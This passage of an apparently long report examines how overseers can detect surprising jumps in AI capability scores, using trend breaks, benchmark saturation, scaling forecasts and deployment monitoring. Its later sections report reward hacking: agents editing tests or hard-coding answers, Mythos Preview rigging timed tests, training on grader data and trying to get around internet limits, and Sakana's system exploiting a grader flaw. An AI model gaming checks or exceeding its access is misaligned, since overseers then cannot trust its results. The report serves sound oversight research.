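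Subtracting half a standard deviation from each result keeps ordinary noise from building up in the running total. If the cumulative sum chart signals when the total passes 4, it detects a steady gain of one standard deviation after about eight results on average. Suppose six models in a row beat their forecasts by 1.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.3 standard deviations. The total goes 0.7, 1.1, 2.0, 2.6, 3.7, 4.5, so the sixth model triggers a signal, although none of the six would have triggered an ordinary control chart. A single result of 3.5 would trigger the control chart at once but bring the running total from zero to only 3.0. The cumulative sum chart also produces more false alarms. When nothing has changed, it signals about once in 340 results, compared with about once in 740 for a control chart that signals only for high scores.

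A developer that counts only models that set a new high could take years to collect eight results. Cumulative sums are better suited to weekly figures, such as a team's output, or to repeated tests of one model during training.

Both charts also require the overseer to know the usual scatter, and eight models are too few to establish it. If errors follow a bell curve and the scatter is known, chance makes a result look at least three standard deviations high 0.135 percent of the time. That rises ninefold, to about 1.2 percent, if the overseer has to estimate the line and the scatter from eight points.

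### Comparison with similar systems

The SEC compared each fund with others in the same line of business, and an overseer can do the same with AI models. This method doesn't require a long history from the developer, so it can flag even a newcomer's first model, but it will miss a jump that every developer makes at once.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and fitted a trend from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5, from rival developer OpenAI, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Because the intervals overlap, these estimates alone can't establish how the two models compare, but Epoch AI had other evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks.

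Comparing developers can also make a jump look less strange. A late-2026 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), pointed out that OpenAI's models had roughly doubled their pace of improvement on the public ECI in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but roughly doubled their pace in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up might therefore be the same change happening later. If so, it is surprising given Anthropic's own past but has a precedent at OpenAI. The choice of baseline also affects how large the speed-up appears. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the recent speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times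 when it included every developer's models.

### What Anthropic made of the jump

Anthropic used the slope ratio much like a performance trigger. Its safety policy included a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for instance by doubling the pace of progress. If the scores showed no acceleration, the company could be reasonably sure that AI wasn't causing any, but if they did show acceleration, someone had to find the cause.

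Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace, and gave four reasons. First, based on interviews with the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from AI. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly because the details were sensitive. Second, the bend in the trend reflected how earlier models had helped to build Mythos Preview, not what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. Third, staff reported large gains in productivity, but Anthropic estimated that these would translate into a much smaller gain in overall progress. Fourth, early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself proved overstated on follow-up. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

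The second reason is sound, but it also makes a trend less useful to overseers, because if a model greatly speeds up research, the capability index won't show it until the next models arrive. The first and fourth reasons depend on Anthropic's own inquiries. The company admitted that following up only the positive claims had introduced some selection bias, and said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

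In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz, writing from outside Anthropic, attributed Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size and added that Anthropic had probably evaluated it after a longer delay than its other models. Opus 4.7 fell on the old trend, which supports the idea that something particular to Mythos had raised its score. This is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up research, because the two models were announced only nine days apart. As late as September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of pace due to AI.

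### Saturated tests and shifting scores

Besides the small number of models, the main difficulty is benchmark saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In the earlier example, with a steepness of 0.2, a gain of five points in capability raises a model's score from 50 to 73 percent on a test at its own level. On a test 20 points below its level, the same gain raises the score from 98.2 to 99.3 percent, a difference so small that a single badly written question could hide it.

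Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, on all ten attempts. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in the AECI were below Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's AECI score more uncertain.

Unexpectedly strong performance can go unnoticed when models score near the maximum on a benchmark. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons had put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview, partly because both models scored near the top of the tests. Some testers had also used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview. Newer, harder benchmarks showed that Mythos Preview was ahead. A benchmark's highest achievable score can also be well below 100 percent. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of its software flaws allowed the required attack, so Epoch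 AI treated 65 percent as a perfect score.

Adding harder tests makes it possible to tell models apart again but changes the scores of older models. Anthropic recalculates the whole AECI whenever it updates the data, although it says the shifts are well within the margins of error. When METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks in January, its estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, even though the models themselves had not changed. If time horizons double every four months, a 55 percent rise equals about two and a half months of progress.

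Converting such figures into months shows how large the possible errors are beside the jump itself:

| Quantity | Approximate months of progress |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's lead over the AECI trend | 5.1 |
| Width of the 95% interval for Opus 5's AECI score | 8.2 |
| Change in GPT-5's time horizon from METR's new tasks | 2.5 |
| Time from Mythos Preview's first internal use to its announcement | 1.4 |

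Even that 95 percent interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Anthropic calculates it by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. This measures how much the score depends on which existing benchmarks are included, but not how much it would change if new ones were written and added.

The last row of the table concerns dates. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. The trend's prediction for February is 1.6 points lower, so counting from that date would lengthen the model's lead to about six and a half months, unless the other models' dates moved as well. But the February version wasn't the finished model. More seriously for overseers, a trigger tied to public release would start a review after staff had been using the model for weeks. In this case Anthropic did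 act earlier. Early signs during training suggested a very capable model, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use.

### Why measurement is getting harder

In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

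Progress is easiest to measure on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can also use those automatic checks to train models, so scores on these tasks may rise faster than ability does elsewhere. An index made up mostly of such tasks could jump when models' judgement about what to research had barely improved, and it could also miss a jump in that judgement.

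Time horizons also depend on human timings, which are less reliable for longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those timings. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This favours performance triggers over fixed thresholds, because an error that inflates every model's horizon equally cancels out when an overseer compares a model with the trend, but can push a model over a fixed threshold. The error does not cancel out if it grows with task length, for instance because more skilled people timed the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

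The units may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model could appear to improve unexpectedly fast just because it is in an easy part of the scale.

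### Who writes the forecast

Someone has to choose the tests, the baseline and the margin for each of these detectors. Anthropic introduced its slope-ratio method in the same document as the result for Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't tell which choices it made before seeing the score. As a precaution against hindsight, the company recalculated the index as of each past release, using only the data available at the time, and checked whether every new model would have looked like a break in the trend. A forecast filed in advance would be stronger evidence, because nobody could adjust the method afterward to make a result look more or less surprising.

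A developer that writes its own forecast can avoid reviews by predicting large gains. Outsiders have less reason to do that, but they also know less. Mowshowitz noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while people inside the companies had been warning of something faster. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speedup was a big surprise relative to Greenblatt's forecast, but many insiders would have found it much less surprising. Both kinds of forecast are useful to an overseer, because developers whose own staff are surprised may not understand what they have built, and public safeguards may rest on outdated information if only outsiders are surprised.

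The forecast also has to stay unchanged once results come in. If Mythos Preview's score were added to the trend, the next equally strong model would look more ordinary. Anthropic's later chart kept the trend line fitted before Mythos Preview, so the jump remained visible.

Even when a threshold is written beforehand, people can disagree about whether it has been met. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's policy of July 2026, which compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The threshold is twice that rate, provided AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of the company, read the policy alongside METR's findings and thought Anthropic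 had already crossed it.

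## Sudden gains in what AI systems can do

A model's score can far exceed a careful forecast even if its underlying skill has grown steadily. Much of the debate about this concerns emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tests, models up to a certain size did about as well as guessing, and scores rose steeply beyond it. Such abilities are hard to predict, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), because the models below that size all seem to perform alike. If so, a developer could not tell from its small, cheap models what its next large one could do.

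### How harsh scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from scoring that gave no credit for nearly right answers. When the same answers got partial credit, the sudden rise often became smooth.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, and one failure ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is p to the tenth power.

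| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

When p rises from 80 to 95 percent, the model gets 1.5 more steps right on average, but its chance of completing the task rises from 11 to 60 percent. At the lower values of p in the table, real progress barely changes the score. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model has a 91 percent chance of scoring zero if p is 50 percent, and still a 55 percent chance if p is 60 percent.

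A developer that records success at each step could therefore forecast the jump only if it also knows how failures cluster. If a model gets either every step of a task right or every step wrong, an 80 percent success rate per step means that it completes 80 percent of tasks. If its failures are spread out so that every attempt contains at least one, it completes no tasks at the same rate per step. The convenient assumption that steps fail independently gives a result between these extremes, so a forecast that relies on it can be far too high or far too low.

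The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that scores can jump without a jump in skill, but it doesn't rule out jumps in skill. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), some abilities follow one curve in small models and a different one in large models. In those cases, no amount of data from small models will predict how well large ones perform.

### Forecasting from scores near zero

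Developers have good formulas for how well a larger model will predict text, but its performance on useful tasks is harder to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple law when researchers train a family of models under controlled conditions. In practice, noisy scores, emergent abilities and differences in training methods frequently break this pattern.

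A method published in November 2026 gets around the problem of near-zero scores by making the test easier. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models part of the solution to each problem, either by showing the beginning of a worked answer or by showing all of it with some words hidden. They also tried letting a stronger model influence the weaker one's choice of words. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew, even for models that scored almost nothing without help, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. In simplified form, their formula is:

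accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × model scale + b × hint level + c))

The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The researchers estimate a, b and c from small models at many hint levels. They then forecast the large model's performance on the original test by setting the hint level to zero and entering the model's scale.

One test of forecasting with hints used Delphi, a family of models that differ mainly in how much computation went into training them. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the models barely scored until training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. When shown half the words of the solution, models trained with a thousandth of that computation scored above 7 percent. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ operations, scored 25.9 percent without hints. A forecast based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, using hints from a stronger model,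 came within 3 percentage points of that score. The standard method, using the same small models, was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

Suppose Delphi's developer had set a performance trigger with a ten-point margin. The largest model's score would have set it off under the standard forecast but not under the hinted one. Some surprises therefore result only from a poor forecasting method. A review of this model would have found a real but foreseeable gain, which is a reason to improve forecasts before relying on a trigger.

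Hinted forecasts have so far been tested under easier conditions than an overseer would face. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their curve after seeing results from models of every size, including the large ones whose scores they then predicted. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, and neither exists for problems that nobody has solved, where a new ability would be most surprising.

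### Why the jump can matter anyway

A sudden jump in scores can need review even when the underlying skill grew smoothly, because many real tasks, like the tests, give no credit for partial success. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has not broken in. A model whose success rate on the whole attack rises from 11 to 60 percent has become far more dangerous to the network's owner. The partial-credit score, which rises by only 1.5 steps, understates that change.

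How dangerous the model already was when it succeeded on 11 percent of attempts depends on what happens after a failure. If the attacker can try again freely and can tell when an attempt has worked, 20 independent attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. In that case, the model was dangerous well before its score jumped, and a trigger based on single attempts goes off too late. If the first failure alerts the defenders and ends the attack, the success rate on a single attempt is the right measure.

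Smooth progress can also produce jumps at different times on tasks of different lengths. On a task with 50 steps, a model that succeeds at 95 percent of steps completes the whole task only 8 percent of the time. Raising its success rate per step to 99 percent raises that to 61 percent. Overseers who have just seen a jump on the ten-step tasks might find nothing unusual on the longer ones, and then see a second jump after a much smaller gain in skill. It makes sense for them to track both scores, using success per step to forecast and success on whole tasks to decide whether safeguards are still adequate.

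### Gains after release

A system can also become more capable after its developer has tested and released it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists several ways this could happen without a new base model. Outsiders may connect the model to new tools, build software that lets it plan and act over many steps, or find better ways to prompt it. The developer may release a series of small updates without testing each one as thoroughly as the original. These changes can arrive faster than a new model, which takes months to train.

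The ten-step task shows how large such gains might be. Suppose a model succeeds at 80 percent of steps, and added software detects each failed step and lets the model retry it once. If the retry is as likely to work as the first try, success per step rises to 96 percent, and success on the whole task rises from 11 to 66 percent. The model itself is unchanged, though it uses somewhat more computing time. The software must detect failures reliably, which is easy when a program crashes but hard when the failure is a bad plan.

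Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples, can have a similar effect because it often draws out abilities the model already had. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites research that found large differences, for this reason, between models trained with similar amounts of computation. Tests before release may therefore underestimate what a model can do, even without sandbagging.

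O'Brien and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which a developer accidentally causes a sudden gain in capability. A company raises its hourly limit on customer prompts. The old limit had forced automated agents to stop after a few minutes, and the new one makes them practical. Startups sell the agents widely, and people soon use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services.

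No test of the model would have shown a jump in this example, because the change didn't make the model itself more capable. A performance trigger for released systems therefore has to compare the whole system, including its tools, usage limits and computing time, with what the developer assumed when it judged the system safe. A developer could start a check whenever it changes one of these itself, but it has to detect changes made by customers through their effects.

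### What monitoring can see

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well developers and users can monitor AI systems after release. For the survey, NIST's AI centre held three workshops with federal staff and outside experts in spring 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The survey lists problems that practitioners reported, so it can't show how often monitoring fails, and it predates the newest systems by more than a year.

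The survey divides monitoring into six kinds, which track whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is open to attack or misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. A sudden gain could show up in several of these. Scores on tests repeated after release might improve, or usage records might show customers handing over much longer tasks. Comparing this evidence with pre-release results would show where the original tests had gone wrong.

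Workshop participants came close to asking for a performance trigger. They wanted developers to establish baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would start corrective action or a review. Rao and colleagues listed baselines and thresholds as gaps, and left open which events should lead a developer to test a model again. One participant said it was unclear what anyone planned to do after detecting an anomaly.

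Most of the survey's discussion of performance is about systems that get worse, for example because the data they receive has changed. This naturally concerns companies, whose products might stop working. But an alarm that goes off only when performance falls will miss a system that has become unexpectedly good at something. Once a baseline existed, it would take little extra work to make the alarm also go off for unexpected gains, like the alarms banks use for unexplained profits.

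Several other gaps would make sudden gains hard to see:

- **Knowledge is scattered.** A developer may not know how a customer uses its model, and the customer may know little about the model. Some employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see.
- **Privacy limits inspection.** Records of conversations can contain sensitive information. Tools that summarise them protect users better but lose detail, and Anthropic's tool Clio can't establish for certain why a user made a request.
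- **Results vary.** The same system can handle the same request differently each time, so one impressive success may be luck. Participants complained that people who monitor systems mostly ignore this uncertainty.
- **Some models are out of reach.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy privately. The developer can neither watch those copies nor recall them.

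Participants also objected that efforts to track AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage. The hypothetical company in *Deployment corrections* learns about the destabilisation campaign from investigative journalists. News reports can reveal harm that has already happened, but a performance trigger is useful mainly if it reveals the new ability before harm occurs.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

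Some sudden gains are obvious to the developer. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began training a new internal model. By 21 September, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the pace "has surprised the mathematicians within OpenAI". The company had published no numerical forecast for comparison, but a developer whose own experts are surprised is a clear candidate for review.

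On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers* (2026) reported that they were organised into 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9 percent led to something in the release. A valid proof remains valid however many other attempts failed, whereas picking the best of 4,000 noisy test scores would exaggerate a model's ability. The failures still matter when estimating how the model would do on the next problem.

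OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4 percent) a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) reported that the company also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours.

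About 45 percent of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but none of the three withdrawn papers included any. The rest depend on human readers to check them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

A reviewer still has to find out what the computer has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, shows code that looks like a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the code also allows zero, which makes the statement false. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it can't detect when a correct proof is of a slightly different theorem from the one intended. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result.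 One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said otherwise, and the blog's author had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

These checks usually take much less work than finding a proof. A mathematician who knows Lean can often read the statement quickly, and a computer does the remaining checks. Some proofs, however, take a lot of computing power to check. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Even then, checking the proof did not require trusting the AI that wrote it, and an outside reviewer needs no access to the model.

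This makes mathematics close to an ideal case for a performance trigger. Checking the proofs can rule out a false result, and OpenAI published enough about its methods to address the possibility that the gain came from an enormous increase in computing power per problem. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by the Pro version of ChatGPT. A real gain is therefore by far the best explanation.

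Proof checking can't establish how original a result is. Scientific American reported that experts who examined an earlier set of OpenAI results said two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Even if those proofs were correct, they could make the model seem to have gone further beyond existing work than it had. Overseers also have to test the model itself to find out whether the same ability would help someone design a weapon or break a code, because checking proofs can't show that.

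### Where nobody can check the answer

No program can check business advice the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Suppose a developer forecasts that managers will prefer its new model's advice to the old model's 60 percent of the time, and they prefer it 80 percent of the time. The new model may give much better advice, or it may have become more confident or more inclined to tell managers what they already believe (sycophancy). If an 80 percent preference is about equally likely under either explanation, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the surprising result does little to show which is correct.

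Rao and colleagues listed a similar problem among the barriers to checking whether a released system still works as intended. Evaluators measure performance against ground truth, meaning answers they know to be correct. After release, these answers are often delayed, expensive or unavailable, which may leave evaluators with no reliable way to tell whether an output is right.

A reviewer can still check the facts and arithmetic in the advice, or ask experienced consultants to judge it without knowing which model wrote it, but neither method shows whether the advice works. To test that, the reviewer could randomly assign managers to one model or the other and wait for the results. If half of all projects succeed with the old model's advice and 60 percent with the new one's, the reviewer would need nearly 400 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a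 standard statistical test. If each project takes two years, the developer will probably have replaced both models before the reviewer has an answer.

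## High scores obtained by cheating

Developers can rarely score what they want from a model directly, so they score something easier to measure. A program counts as working if it passes a set of tests, and medical advice counts as good if another model rates it highly. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted. For example, a model that can't fix a program may delete the test that the program fails, or write the expected answers into the program. The problem is worst for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. NIST points out that agents can often run code and reach the internet, which gives them many ways around a test.

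Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that gets a high reward, including a shortcut the model found by accident. The same shortcut may then work on every similar task, so the score can jump without any improvement in the model's skill. An overseer who sees only the score can't distinguish this from a real gain in capability. Such reward hacking is the closest AI counterpart to the false returns that the SEC looked for, except that the developer may also be fooled, as the managers of Barings were.

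### Stronger agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how exploitation of flawed rewards changes as agents become more capable. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari video game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, each close to what a designer would want but not identical to it, and measured the true reward separately. As they made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their neural networks, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

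In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was short journeys, but the reward was based on average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the joining cars. This raised the average speed, because the far more numerous cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but it also raised the average journey time, because the joining cars were stuck.

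These shifts were hard to predict from smaller agents' results, so Pan and colleagues proposed anomaly detection. Instead of using the reward, their detectors compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent in the same situations, and gave higher anomaly scores to agents whose actions differed more. Pan and colleagues tested the detectors on 74 agents, 38 of which were problematic. The table shows how often a detector would rank a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

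| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Average difference in actions (Jensen–Shannon) | Average difference in actions (Hellinger) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals wrongly weighted | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
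| Traffic bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. The best detector also changed from task to task, which is a problem for an overseer who doesn't know what flaw to expect.

A trigger based on the measured reward might have caught the sudden shifts, because that reward rose sharply as the true reward fell. But it would have missed another of the paper's results. When traffic agents had finer control over acceleration, the measured reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward dropped.

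### Sakana's hundredfold speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit.

Outsiders checked the kernels produced by Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" and could not confirm the claimed speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring program and so avoided correctness tests for some kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels, and compares the exploit to marking one's own homework.

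The size of the claim was a good reason to check it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) later estimated the physical limits for 59 problems of this kind and found that a perfect kernel would run, on average, about 7.5 times as fast as PyTorch's. Some problems allow larger speedups, and the estimate used a newer version of PyTorch, but a hundredfold gain should still have looked strange.

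Sakana's researchers then measured how much such loopholes affected scores. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), they ran their kernel-writing system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for this work. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it dropped to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Such heavy-tailed errors make an extreme score less believable than a merely good one.

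It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. In one KernelBench problem, the last steps subtract a number from itself, so the answer is always zero. A kernel can skip the slow multiplication at the start, write zeros and pass. One could call that a clever optimisation, but it isn't evidence of the ability to write fast kernels.

### Mythos Preview's timing exploit

Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a language model. The average speedup was 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 51.9 times for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of just over four times.

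In a timed test, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In a separate forecasting test, the model found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasts on that data. Anthropic had not seen either exploit in these tests before.

Anthropic does not report that an implausible score revealed the exploits. Its software checks every transcript, the record of what a model did during a test, for cheating and technical faults. Anthropic excluded the affected runs from the figure of 51.9. It also had people check every top-scoring run by hand, which is a crude performance trigger. A trigger with a numerical margin would have been unreliable here, because scores obtained without cheating had doubled between the two previous models, so an exploit that added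 another 50 percent could have passed for normal progress.

Mythos Preview also produced a result whose inflation was too small to trigger any review. After speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code in search of a lucky timing. It noted a typical time of 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. The 1.4 percent difference was entirely luck and arose in the same way as the optimizer's curse.

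### How often models cheat

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents tables of artificial data and asked them to build the predictor with the best score on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on a hidden test. In one task, records from the same source, such as a user or a device, appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's earlier results instead of predicting new ones. This shortcut didn't help on the hidden test because it contained only new sources.

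Two AI judges classed 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, which often logged no experiments at all, to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the instructions reduced the average by only 6.2 points, to 54 percent. In the runs where they cheated, most of the agents usually named the shortcut or questioned their own method. The two judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs, and a third judge, unrelated to any of the agents, put the rate at 59.5 percent.

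*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first posted in November 2025) reports much lower rates. It tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming problems, with test files that the agents could read and edit. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Claude Code hard-coded the expected answers in 2.1 percent of cases and OpenAI's Codex in 0.7 percent. Google's Gemini CLI altered a test file once. Claude Code also submitted guesswork in 20.7 percent of cases, such as a program that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer for large ones. The tests for the other nine problems rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, so an honest program could fail. Cheating was far more common on these nine, with each agent hard-coding answers for between two and four of them.

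Neither figure is a base rate for ordinary work. *BAITBENCH* gave every agent a shortcut and asked for the highest score, while agents could solve most of the *EvilGenie* problems honestly. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview's training found a narrower and more serious behavior that was much rarer. The model tried to get around limits on its internet access in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent.

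In rubric-based training, an AI judge scores open-ended answers against written criteria, and the model being trained can exploit any bias in the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such biases. Their judge gave a small model a bonus for one feature, such as praising its own answer or using certain words, and they tracked a second score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the judge's score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

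Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The exploit took hold anywhere between training steps 68 and 478, and sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Outside an experiment, developers have no clean score for comparison, and they hope to see the judge's score rise.

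### Hidden tests

A reviewer can repeat the test on questions the model has never seen. In the *BAITBENCH* task scored by accuracy, the typical cheating run did 25 percentage points worse on the hidden test, compared with half a point for the typical honest run. The judges had seen the hidden scores when they decided which runs had cheated, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. About 70 percent of the honest runs also did at least slightly worse on the hidden test, so a small drop doesn't show that a run cheated.

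The *EvilGenie* results give a better idea of how often hidden tests misjudge whether a program cheated. Across three agents and 145 fair problems, nine programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Five involved stored answers or guesswork, and four were genuine attempts with a mistake. The hidden tests also missed three programs that relied on guesswork but happened to pass every test. They couldn't catch Gemini altering a test file, because the program it wrote was correct.

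Hidden tests are only useful if they don't share the visible tests' flaws. Fresh inputs would not expose a kernel that exploits the clock, because the clock would be wrong for those too.

### Physical limits

For a program's speed, a reviewer can sometimes use a hard limit, as Markopolos did with the options market:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (data moved ÷ peak data rate)

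Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through an example on an Nvidia H100 chip. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations. The chip can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data needs at least 0.029 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. If a kernel's measured time is below 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong.

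This check raises few false alarms if the reviewer has calculated the limit correctly, but it misses cheating that keeps the reported time above the limit. For example, cheating can cut a kernel's reported time from 0.5 to 0.2 milliseconds, a 2.5-times speedup, without breaking the limit.

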